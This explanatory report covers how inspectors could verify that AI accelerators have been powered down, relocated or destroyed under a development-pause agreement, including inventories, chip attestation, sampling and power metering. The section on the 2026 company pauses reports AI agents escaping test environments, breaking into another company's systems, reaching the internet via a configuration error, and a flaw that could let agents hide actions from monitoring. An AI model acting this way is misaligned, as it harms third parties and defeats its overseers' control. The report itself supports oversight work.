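# Verifying that AI accelerators have been powered down, moved or destroyed

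## What inspectors would be asked to confirm

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement have done what they promised. Several recent proposals to limit or pause AI development would require verifying what happens to the computer hardware that AI systems run on. A state might have to switch off some of its AI processors, move them to supervised sites, reassign them to permitted uses, or destroy them. The other parties would send inspectors to confirm that it had done so.

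### From accelerator to data centre

An accelerator is a processor built for AI computation, together with its high-bandwidth memory and the circuit board that carries both. The usual yardstick is NVIDIA's H100, which performs 989 trillion 16-bit (FP16) operations a second. One "H100-equivalent" is that much computing capacity in any make of chip.

A server is a single computer that holds several accelerators, often eight, along with ordinary processors and network ports. Servers sit in a rack, a tall metal cabinet that supplies them with power and connections. In some products, the whole rack works as one machine. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, for example, fills a rack with 72 accelerators. Fast network links join servers and racks into a cluster, so that they can share one large job. A data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters, along with their electricity supply and cooling.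 The largest AI data centres hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

AI accelerators do two kinds of work. Training creates or changes an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers using vast amounts of data. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Most accelerators can do both, which causes much of the difficulty in verification.

### Why the limits fall on hardware

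Nobody can confidently predict what an AI model will be able to do before it is trained, so governments cannot easily ban dangerous systems directly, as they would presumably prefer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they would rather limit capabilities directly, but use the amount of computation as a stand-in. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification also acknowledges that the most capable models tend to be the ones with the largest training runs, but that the match is imperfect.

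Computation is easier to inspect than models or algorithms because it needs hardware that an inspector can find, whereas anyone can copy a model or an algorithm as a file. Accelerators are expensive and specialised, frontier training takes thousands of them, and their supply chain is very narrow. NVIDIA designs the vast majority. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips inside them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by members of a research group that favours a long pause, says that going well beyond today's frontier would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone cheating would have to explain away all of those chips throughout that period.

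Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, working at half their peak speed in an 8-bit format, need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the larger amount to train. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. A large data centre is therefore a serious worry even if it runs unsupervised for only an afternoon, while a handful of accelerators in a university basement is a minor one.

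However, the amount of hardware becomes a less reliable proxy for AI capability as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink at the same rate, and a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single H100 within three years. They therefore want restrictions on research as well as hardware.

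### The company pauses of 2026

Two companies paused some of their AI training in 2026, and the episode shows that an announced pause can be far from a proven one. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

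Anthropic's models had also entered outside computer systems without authorisation during tests. The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and had since resumed most of the work. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI said it resumed training on 1 October, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

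The only evidence for each of these pauses is the company's word. Neither company described switching off any accelerators, and no outsider appears to have published confirmation that the training stopped. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay a model, but this notice was not an inspection. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but it was to cover the incidents rather than the pause. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and they had not verified the repairs that OpenAI reported.

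An outsider would have had little to look at, though that is no reason to think that either company lied. Analysts in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* pointed out that existing models could go on serving customers during a pause in training, so the buildings would still draw power. Whether one category of training has stopped depends on the company's internal job schedules.

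Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing by purpose and submit the log to audit. In their example, a company that slows down cuts the share of computing it uses to improve capabilities from 66 to 20 percent, while 51 percent serves customers. The accelerators stay on throughout. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their method would not work against a company determined to cheat, though they think further measures could hold the error to about 6 percent.

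Between rival states the standard of proof would be higher still. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that a state may refuse to limit its own AI work if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same. They expect that cheats could get round technical monitoring, whether built into chips or attached from outside, until research makes substantial progress. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The writer disclaims any expertise, but the reasoning is sound, because checking whether a machine has electricity is much easier than finding out what it is computing.

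### Powered down, moved or converted, destroyed

An inspector might be asked to check a server with eight H100s in a company's data centre. The host is the company, or the state whose site is inspected, and the inspector acts for the other parties. The host declares the server and its accelerators. Once the inspector has verified these entries, they become part of the baseline inventory, the list of identifiers and locations against which the parties will judge later changes. To verify an entry, the inspector must authenticate the object as well as count it, which means establishing that it is what the host declares it to be, because eight dead boards in the right casing would pass a count.

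If the agreement requires the host to power the server down, its accelerators should be de-energised, meaning that they have no electrical supply and cannot compute until somebody restores it. An idle accelerator has power but is running no work, so it could start a job as soon as the inspector leaves the room. Inspectors can confirm that the accelerators are de-energised only at the time of the visit. For the weeks between visits, the other parties need continuity of knowledge, which is the assurance from seals, cameras or human presence that nothing changed between two inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states use nuclear material for peaceful purposes, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to maintain it.

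The host might instead have to move the server to a supervised site or reassign it to a permitted use. The inspector then relies on a chain of custody, which is an unbroken record of where the server was and who held it, backed by seals or escorts. If the record has a gap, the inspector would need to authenticate the server again, because the one that arrived may not be the one that left.

Conversion changes the hardware or its connections so that it can serve permitted uses but not prohibited ones. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so Scher and colleagues suggest slow network cables as one way to let a cluster run inference but not training. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, described a "hardwired pause" in which factories would stop making chips that can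 train new models and would make inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training requires. This is replacement more than conversion, and somebody would still have to account for the large stock of older accelerators. Ordinary inference chips are not restrictive enough. MIRI warns that a determined state might train on the specialised chips already on the market, however inefficiently, unless the designers had set out to prevent it.

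An accelerator is destroyed when it is so damaged that nobody can practicably use it or its valuable parts again. The most important part of confirming this is authenticating the hardware, because an inspector could otherwise watch counterfeit boards being shredded while the real ones remain usable.

| Outcome | Can an inspector see it at one visit? | Must someone watch afterwards? | How fast can the host undo it? |
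|---|---|---|---|
| Powered down | Yes, but only for the time of the visit | Yes, for as long as the obligation lasts | As fast as it can restore power and restart the machines |
| Moved | The arrival, yes; the journey needs a chain of custody | Yes, at the new site | In the time a return shipment takes, or sooner if only the use changed |
| Converted | New cables, usually; a change inside a chip may need tests | Yes, if the host can reverse the change | Anything from a recabling job to a wait for new chips |
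| Destroyed | Yes, if the inspector authenticates the accelerator and witnesses the damage | Not the remains, but replacements matter | Only by obtaining other accelerators |

The last column is relevant to breakout time, the time a party would need to reach a prohibited result after deciding to break the agreement. That includes the time to restore power and then complete the training. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world had decommissioned its existing AI chips and the supply chain behind them. They do not recommend such decommissioning because they think monitoring can be sufficient at a lower cost, but other advocates of a pause disagree.

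No procedure applied to the eight H100s can reveal a ninth that the host never declared. Inspectors need other methods to check for undeclared stock, meaning accelerators that exist but were never in the baseline inventory. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the problem into accounting for the use of known data centres and establishing that no hidden ones exist.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most complete text on these obligations is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They advocate a halt, and their proposal has no legal force. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, and they present most of its numbers as best guesses. The agreement aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China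 would lead a coalition of states, each with a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10²³ operations. A hardware limit supports these thresholds. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, if the chips share a site, have fast links between them or work together on the same jobs. Two eight-accelerator H100 servers in one building are exactly at the limit, three exceed it, and a single GB200 NVL72 far exceeds it.

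Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 as a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would exceed the limit, and anyone who stayed below it would need those two years to reach the prohibited level of training. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. They expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and probably clusters of 10,000 too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

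Each state would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to bring all its covered clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of them. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would have to update it at least every 90 days. Splitting a cluster to escape the rule would be a violation. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their machines to a larger site, under rules on notice and approval, and use them remotely.

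Most declared accelerators could go on working under Article VII, which provides for continuous on-site verification, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and repeat runs of declared work. If the Technical Body judges that these methods cannot give sufficient assurance, the host must switch the hardware off, and inspectors or other approved mechanisms must continually verify that it stays off. (*Article VII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same clause but calls the inspecting body the ISIA.) This shutdown requirement could apply widely in the early years. Scher and colleagues think that owners could bypass today's remote monitoring, and that until it matures, accelerators will need either a constant presence on site or a shutdown.

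Under Article V, broken, surplus or retired accelerators count as working ones until the Technical Body has arranged for their destruction to be certified, and no state may destroy accelerators without oversight. Otherwise, a state could write off a thousand accelerators as scrap and ship them to a hidden site, and the inventory would look the same as if they had been destroyed.

The draft gives much less detail on method. Scher and colleagues leave the approved destruction techniques to an annex they have not written. To verify that chips are powered off, they name inspectors and "other" mechanisms but don't describe what an inspector would measure, seal or film.

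## Identifying and counting the declared accelerators

Inspectors need a baseline inventory to verify that accelerators have been powered down, moved or destroyed, because it is the only agreed record of what was there before. Suppose an inspector finds 90,000 accelerators switched off in a data centre that held 100,000 in the spring. The other 10,000 may be running somewhere else, but without the inventory the inspector wouldn't know they were missing. If the host claims to have moved or shredded hardware, the inspector also needs the inventory to check which accelerators were supposed to go.

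In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also propose starting with inspections. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips against the host's report, and then set up cameras to make sure that the declared chips do not leave. They think this could begin immediately because it requires access to the buildings, not new technology.

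### Making the inventory

The host should hand over a declaration, such as the register that MIRI's draft requires, before any inspector arrives. Otherwise it could adjust the list to fit what the inspectors find. A site diagram goes with the declaration and shows each hall, row and rack, as well as the loading docks, spare-parts store and repair bench, where loose accelerators are easy to overlook. START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear arms, offers a precedent. Scher and colleagues note that it included a classified agreement to exchange site diagrams and coordinates for the declared weapons. Their draft also asks states to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as other computers, which would leave inspectors with much less sorting to do.

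Inspectors then work through the racks. A site with 100,000 accelerators in eight-accelerator servers has 12,500 servers, or 3,125 racks at four servers to a rack. The same number of accelerators would fill about 1,390 GB200 NVL72 racks. Counting racks is quick, but reading the identifier on every accelerator may mean sliding out and opening each server. If each server takes ten minutes, which is an assumption and perhaps a generous one, ten teams working eight-hour days would need 26 days to check all 12,500.

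The teams tag each accelerator in a rack, then close and seal the rack before going on to the next. The host must not move equipment in the meantime. Without the seals, a crew could move servers from a hall the inspectors had finished to one they had not reached, and the inspectors would count the same servers twice. Each line of the finished inventory gives a rack position, an identifier, a tag number and a seal number. Technicians also replace accelerators that fail, so the list will soon be wrong, even if nobody cheats, unless somebody records each replacement.

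### Why a correct count can be worthless

The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026) describes an alleged fraud of the kind that inspectors should expect. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the defendants and their associates sent large quantities of them on to China without a licence. To satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, they allegedly filled the company's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas, or "dummy" servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and fix them to the dummies and their boxes. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers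 to China* (2026) dates that inspection to December 2025.

These are accusations, and no court has ruled on them. But the method would clearly work against anyone who only counted boxes and compared stickers with invoices. A state would have far more resources than a few brokers, and could put older, weaker chips under the right covers instead of using empty casings. These chips would draw power and respond to commands.

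### Five means of identification

| Means | What a match shows | Does it work without power? | How a host could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | A label with the right number is on the device | Yes | Print a copy, or move the label |
| Firmware identifier | The software reported the right number | No | Alter the software that reports it |
| Attestation key | A chip holding a certified key produced the reply | No | Extract the key, or pass the question to a chip elsewhere |
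| Physical fingerprint | This is the same part that the inspector recorded before | Yes, if it uses surface features | Keep the recorded part and replace what is attached to it |
| Applied tag | The inspector's tag is still there | Yes | Copy a simple tag, or move it with the part that carries it |

The printed serial number is the easiest to use. NVIDIA (2023) explains in a customer guide that each of its data-centre accelerators has a visible serial number with a bar code. The same number is available through the accelerator's driver and, on many servers, through the management controller, a small separate computer used to manage the machine. Reading the numbers electronically would spare inspectors from opening thousands of servers, but some servers have no such controller. NVIDIA also warns in the manual for its command-line tool that several processors on one board may share a board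 serial number, and it recommends another identifier, the UUID, for anyone who needs consistency. More seriously, the host runs the software and could alter it to display any number.

Attestation is meant to solve that problem with cryptography. According to Edgeless Systems, a vendor of confidential-computing software, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each H100 during production and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip computes a short digest of its own firmware when it starts up. The inspector sends it a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number and the digest together. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from the private key, and the random number shows that the reply is not a recording. The key is in the processor itself, so it stays there even if somebody changes the board, the cover and every label.

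In the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne says that such attestation can already show outsiders that a chip is a genuine NVIDIA product with current security updates. He also calls the existing tools a patchwork that lacks the precise standards an agreement would need. The H100 was the first NVIDIA accelerator with these features, so inspectors would have to identify older models some other way.

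Rival states would have a harder time trusting attestation than a company's customers do, because the certificates lead back to the manufacturer. For its switch trays, NVIDIA describes a chain from its own root authority down to the individual factory that certifies each device. A government that could compel NVIDIA to certify a false device would defeat the check, and American inspectors would have the same worry about Chinese accelerators. Independent experts can't easily check whether the attestation is trustworthy, because *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the design as proprietary and lacking public specifications. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart add that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Even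 with the key intact, a dummy server with a network cable could forward the inspector's question to the real accelerator in another building and return a valid reply, so inspectors would have to disconnect the server from the network first.

Genuine hardware can fail attestation too. NVIDIA has warned that when it repairs an accelerator by permanently disabling a faulty memory channel, the measurements used in attestation change, and older drivers then report a mismatch. If only 1 percent of accelerators had this problem, a sample of 3,000 would produce about 30 false alarms. An agreement therefore needs a second test for devices that fail the first, or inspectors will soon learn to ignore failures.

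Physical fingerprints don't depend on the manufacturer's honesty. Manufacturing leaves small random differences in the surface of a circuit board and in its solder joints. An inspector could photograph a patch under magnification and compare it with the same patch on a later visit. Copying the pattern should be very difficult, but a match shows only that the patch is the same. If the photograph covers only the edge of the board, the host could remove the processor from the middle and leave the fingerprint untouched. Photographing the boundary between the processor package and the board would be better, because separating them would disturb the pattern.

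An applied tag has to go in the right place for the same reason. A bar-code sticker on a heat sink identifies the heat sink, not the processor beneath it. A dab of clear resin containing scattered reflective flakes is much harder to copy than a bar code, and if it joins the processor package to the board, nobody can lift off the processor without breaking the resin.

The most convincing identification would probably combine these methods. While the accelerator still has power, the inspector checks its attestation key, then records its fingerprint or attaches a tag to it. After the shutdown, the inspector can no longer check the key, but can use the fingerprint or tag to match the board to the accelerator that passed the check.

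### Authentication by test

A more direct way to authenticate an accelerator is to make it do some work. The inspector brings a reference H100, obtained independently of the host, and gives it and the sampled device the same job with freshly chosen numbers. The job could be a long chain of matrix multiplications, the operation that dominates AI training. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with 16,384 rows each takes about 2 × 16,384³, or 8.8 trillion, operations, which an H100 at its peak speed would finish in about 9 milliseconds. A chain of 100,000 multiplications, each starting from the previous result, would take it about 15 minutes. A chip with a third of the speed would take about 45 minutes, and an empty casing would return no result. Real chips fall short of their peak speed, so the inspector compares the sampled device's time with the reference unit's and not with the data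 sheet.

The job should also fill the declared memory and use the links between accelerators. NVIDIA's H800, made for the Chinese market, is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, so a test on a single accelerator could easily miss the difference.

A speed test can show that a device is at least as fast as the host declared, but it cannot rule out that the device is faster. NVIDIA's manual lists ordinary commands that lock an accelerator's clock speed or cap its power, so a host with a quota measured in H100-equivalents could slow down its best chips and declare them as weaker models. Labels, attestation and physical inspection are better protection against this.

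All of this has to happen before the shutdown, or the agreement must let inspectors switch a sample back on. If neither is possible, they can compare an unpowered device with a reference unit by weight or X-ray. Weighing will expose a crude dummy, but the host can add ballast. An X-ray is more useful because it shows whether the package contains a large processor and its stacks of memory. It may not distinguish a working chip from a dead one, or an H100 from an H800. Baker and colleagues list matching a detailed scan of a chip to its design as an unsolved research problem. Still, inspectors of accelerators have an easier task than inspectors of nuclear warheads, who are not allowed to see the design.

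### How many accelerators to check

Testing every accelerator may be impractical, so inspectors would test a random sample. The International Atomic Energy Agency has the same problem with containers of uranium, and the IAEA (1982) safeguards manual has a formula for it:

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of items to check, N is the number declared, and d is the number of false items inspectors want to be able to catch. β is the accepted chance of missing the fraud, so a 95 percent chance of detection means β = 0.05. Finding a single false item counts as detection.

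The formula is derived from the probability that the sample misses all d false items. It misses the first with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, it misses the second with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), because all n sampled items are among the remaining N − 1, and so on down to 1 − n/(N − d + 1) for the last. The average of those denominators is N − (d − 1)/2. Using this average for every item, the probability of missing them all is about (1 − n/(N − (d − 1)/2))^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. The result is approximate, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that an exact calculation reduces the IAEA's sample by at most three items in all the cases relevant to safeguards.

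The IAEA calculates d from the amount of material whose loss it wants to detect. In one of its examples, a plant has 12,000 containers with 20 kilograms of uranium each, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kilograms. That loss would empty 75 containers, so d is 75, and the inspectors need to check 470 containers. For accelerators, the equivalent of that amount is the computing capacity that would be dangerous if it went missing. The table shows the result for a site with 100,000 declared H100s and 95 percent detection. The last column applies Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed to the training limit in their draft.

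| False accelerators (d) | Checks needed (n) | Share of the site | Time the missing H100s need for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 298 | 0.3% | 12 days |
| 100 | about 2,950 | 3% | 4 months |
| 16 | about 17,000 | 17% | 2 years |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95% | 32 years |

Sampling can detect a large fraud with relatively few checks. A few inspectors could test 298 accelerators in days, and they would have a 95% chance of catching a host that had removed 1,000. But reliably detecting the loss of 16, the limit for an unmonitored cluster in MIRI's draft, takes about 17,000 checks at a site of this size. To catch small diversions, inspectors need either a full count or seals on every rack that they can check at each visit.

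The IAEA manual proves that a host gains nothing by spreading the fraud across many sites if inspectors choose the sample at each site as though the whole loss had occurred there. Suppose a host has ten data centres with 100,000 accelerators each and removes 100 from each. With 300 checks at each site, the inspectors would have a 74 percent chance of missing the fraud at any one site, but only about a 5 percent chance (0.74 to the tenth power) of missing it at all ten.

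The calculation depends on how the inspectors draw the sample. They have to pick individual accelerators from the whole site, not whole servers. Opening 38 servers and checking all eight accelerators in each would be a convenient way to check 304, but if the host had packed its 1,000 false accelerators into 125 servers, the inspectors would open at least one of those servers only about 32 percent of the time. The host must also not learn which accelerators were picked while it can still move hardware.

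The formula also assumes that every false device fails its test. If the test catches only half of them, the sample has to be roughly twice as large. A host that replaces an H100 with a chip of half the speed gains only half an H100-equivalent, so it would have to replace 2,000 H100s to gain 1,000 H100-equivalents. The inspectors would then need only about 149 checks, but each would have to be a workload test, because opening the casing would not reveal the substitution.

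### What the inventory would give away

Governments and companies would object to handing over such a list. A rival could learn from it how much computing power each site has and how the machines connect, and might use the serial numbers to trace the supply chain. If the list covered a military data centre, an enemy might also use it to choose targets. Harack, Trager and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security trade-off in *Verification for International AI Governance*, because the openness that proves compliance may make a state less secure. They consider it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

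A host can disclose less by submitting hashes instead of the entries themselves. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a piece of data, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from it or find a different entry that gives the same string. The host hashes the serial number and position of each of its 100,000 accelerators and gives the hashes to the inspectors, who draw 298 at random. The host reveals those entries, and the inspectors recompute the hashes to confirm that nothing has changed, then test the devices. The other 99,702 entries stay secret, but the host cannot alter them after learning which ones the inspectors drew.

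Hashing alone would not keep the serial numbers secret. The examples in NVIDIA's guide have 13 digits, which allows ten trillion combinations. A computer trying a billion a second would test them all in under three hours, and adding a rack position from a known floor plan would not make the search much harder. The host must therefore add a long secret random number to each entry before hashing it. But the host could then list one accelerator twice, and the two hashes would look unrelated. The seals help prevent this, because one accelerator cannot be in two sealed racks at once.

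Neither side should control the draw of racks to inspect, since it could use that control to hide fraud or to spy. Each side could seal a random number in an envelope before they open both and combine the numbers to choose the racks.

This works well for detecting large frauds, where the inspectors see only 0.3 percent of the entries. It works much less well for smaller ones, because 17,000 checks would open a sixth of the list and a full count would open all of it. Hashing also cannot hide the number of entries or the location of the building. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, and a state that puts its accelerators inside a military base will find any inventory much harder to accept.

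## Powered down: what it means and how it can be measured

Once inspectors have a verified inventory, the host can report that the accelerators on it are "off". That could mean anything from sitting idle with the power on to having been removed from their servers and stored on a shelf. An agreement has to specify which condition it requires, because some are much easier to check than others and some take much longer to undo.

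### Five conditions called "off"

| Condition | Evidence that distinguishes it | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| No job scheduled | An empty queue in the host's own records | Seconds |
| Idle | Low power draw, little heat, no traffic between servers | Seconds |
| Disabled by firmware | A test job fails, and attestation confirms the firmware version | Minutes to hours, unless somebody else holds the key |
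| De-energised | No voltage at the rack and a visible break in the supply | Hours, perhaps days for a large site |
| Dismantled, with parts stored apart | Empty slots, and a matching count of parts in the store | Weeks |

The times are rough estimates, and an inspectorate should measure them at a real site before relying on them.

An empty job queue is the weakest evidence that accelerators are idle. Large clusters have a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines, and the host can show inspectors that the scheduler's queue is empty. But the host also controls the scheduler's logs, and an engineer can log in to a server and start a program without using the scheduler.

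Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device, and the host could install a version that blocks jobs. Inspectors could check the version by attestation and confirm that a test job fails. However, a failed test proves only that jobs submitted the usual way won't run, and the firmware might contain a hidden command that lets them run again. The accelerator also still has power, so an inspector with a power meter could not tell it from an idle one.

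An inspector can confirm that a rack is de-energised by following the routine electricians use, which is to open the breaker, lock it open, and test the conductors for voltage. Electricians also try the tester on a live circuit before and after, in case it is broken. The inspector should bring the tester, and should use it at the rack as well as at the switchboard because many data-centre racks have two independent supplies and keep running if only one is cut.

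Dismantling goes further than de-energising, because the host takes the accelerators out of their servers and stores them away from the power supplies, cables and switches they need. If refitting one server takes an hour, 50 technicians working eight-hour days would need about a month to restore 12,500 servers. If the accelerators were only de-energised and took six hours to power up and restart, the host could then pass the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose in less than three more hours, leaving the other parties very little time to respond.

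### Why idleness is hard to confirm

Suppose the host says that its 100,000 accelerators are idle and invites the inspectors to read the electricity meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA A100, the predecessor of the H100, drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts across five idle conditions. At 70 watts each, 100,000 idle accelerators draw 7 megawatts (MW). The server version of the H100 is rated for up to 700 watts. If 1,000 of the accelerators were secretly running at that level, each would draw 630 watts more than an idle one, raising the total by 0.63 MW, or 9 percent.

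A 9 percent rise is harder to notice because idle power varies. The A100 drew 62.9 watts before any program had used it, and at least 73.4 watts once a program and its data were in memory, even though nothing was running. Straight after heavy work it drew 96.2 watts, which fell to 76.5 within seconds. An increase of only 6.3 watts in each accelerator's idle draw would add as much to the total as running 1,000 accelerators at full power.

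The host could exploit this by leaving a program loaded on every accelerator while the inspectors record the normal idle level, which would be 7.34 MW. Later it could unload the program from them all, reducing the total to 6.29 MW, and use the difference to run about 1,650 accelerators at full power. The meter would again read 7.34 MW. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, those 1,650 would reach the training limit in about a week. The exact number of accelerators depends on how closely an H100 resembles an A100, and on whether unloading the program brings the draw all the way back down. In practice, the inspectors would probably find this even harder to detect, because a site meter also records the power used by the servers' ordinary processors, the fans and the cooling plant, which changes with the weather.

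If the host cuts the power to the hall instead, the table assumes that lights, alarms and cameras still use only 50 kilowatts (kW). The 1,000 hidden accelerators would add 0.7 MW to that.

| Accelerators secretly at full power | Rise in a 7 MW idle hall | Rise in a de-energised hall using 50 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 kW (0.14%) | 11 kW (22%) |
| 100 | 63 kW (0.9%) | 70 kW (140%) |
| 1,000 | 630 kW (9%) | 700 kW (1,400%) |

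Cutting the power is therefore much easier to verify than idleness. The correct reading is close to zero in any hall with any hardware, so inspectors don't need to know how much power an idle accelerator should draw or trust the host's figure for it. They might even notice 16 running accelerators, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, whereas in the idle hall a 1 percent meter error would be seven times as large as the signal from those 16.

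The host may have an honest reason to prefer leaving machines idle to powering them down, because some will probably fail when it switches them back on and restarting the rest will take time. An agreement could compensate the host for failed machines, which seems easier than proving that 100,000 powered accelerators are doing nothing.

### What each instrument can measure

**The utility meter** records the electricity a site draws from the grid. It usually belongs to the electricity company, so it is more independent than instruments on the site, although in some countries the same government might control both the company and the accelerators. Its main weakness is that it misses electricity from other sources. Most large data centres have backup generators, and some have their own gas turbines. Fuel that could run all 100,000 accelerators for a day could run 1,000 of them for 100 days. The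 batteries that supply power until the generators start are a smaller problem, but a set that could run the whole hall for five minutes could run 1,000 accelerators for more than eight hours. A shutdown must therefore disconnect the batteries and generators as well as the grid. Inspectors should also record the fuel levels and the running-hour counter on each generator.

Batteries can also disguise work without supplying any net energy. Training draws power in a cycle of about a second, as the accelerators alternate between computing and exchanging results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) that a battery that discharged during computing and recharged during the exchange would make the load at the meter look flat. Datacentre operators may install such batteries innocently, because grid operators want smoother loads. The remedy is to put a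 meter between the battery and the accelerators, or on the battery itself, since its charging would follow the same cycle.

**Feeder and rack meters** measure smaller areas. A feeder is a cable that supplies one hall or row, and many racks have a meter in the unit that distributes power to the servers. A rack of 32 H100s draws about 2.2 kW when idle and about 22 kW at full power, not counting the rest of the servers. A rack meter would therefore easily detect a group of hidden accelerators that a site meter might miss. But the host normally owns these meters, and they report over its network. Inspectors would have to install their own, and the site in this example has 3,125 racks.

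The host could respond by spreading the work across all its accelerators in short bursts. If every accelerator ran at full power for one second in a hundred, the site would do as much hidden work as 1,000 accelerators running constantly, but each rack's average power draw would rise by only 9 percent. A meter that recorded power every second should detect the bursts, but a monthly total would not.

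**Current clamps** fit around a cable and measure the magnetic field of the current in it. An inspector can use their own clamp and attach it without cutting anything. If the clamp encloses both the outgoing and the return wire, their fields cancel and it reads zero even when the machine is running at full power. It also misses any supply cable that it doesn't enclose. Recent research on accelerators uses a type called the Rogowski coil. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes its coil as having no response to steady direct current, so the coil is good at recording the rapid changes that computation causes but poor at distinguishing an idle accelerator from an unplugged one. To confirm a shutdown, inspectors would want a clamp that measures direct current.

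**Heat and coolant flow** can be used to check the electrical meters, because nearly all the electricity a server uses ends up as heat. If a building gives off more heat than its metered electricity could produce, it probably has another power supply. In a water-cooled hall, the heat removed equals the water's flow rate multiplied by its temperature rise and its heat capacity. A flow of 167 litres a second carries away 7 MW if the water warms by 10°C, and another 0.63 MW would warm it by a further 0.9°C. The host owns the sensors in the cooling plant, but inspectors could strap their own to the outside of the pipes. Those sensors could still miss heat that is stored for some hours in a tank of chilled water or leaves through a separate loop. In a de-energised hall, the water should settle at the temperature of the room, so a warm return pipe is suspicious.

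Inspectors can check for **fan noise** with just a microphone or their ears. A hall of air-cooled servers is very loud, and one running server would stand out in a silent hall. But fans may also turn in idle servers, liquid-cooled machines need far fewer fans, and a host could hide a few servers in an insulated cabinet. Listening for fans is useful during a walk through the hall, but silence by itself is weak evidence that the servers are off.

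**Network silence** shows only that machines aren't working together across the cables under observation, so they could still be computing. A host can copy the training data into the hall beforehand and then disconnect the hall from the outside world. Eight accelerators in one server can exchange data without using the hall's network, and so can the 72 in a GB200 NVL72 rack. The host also controls the switches that count the traffic, so inspectors would need their own taps on the cables. The check is simpler in a de-energised hall, where the switches have no power and the optical fibres should be dark.

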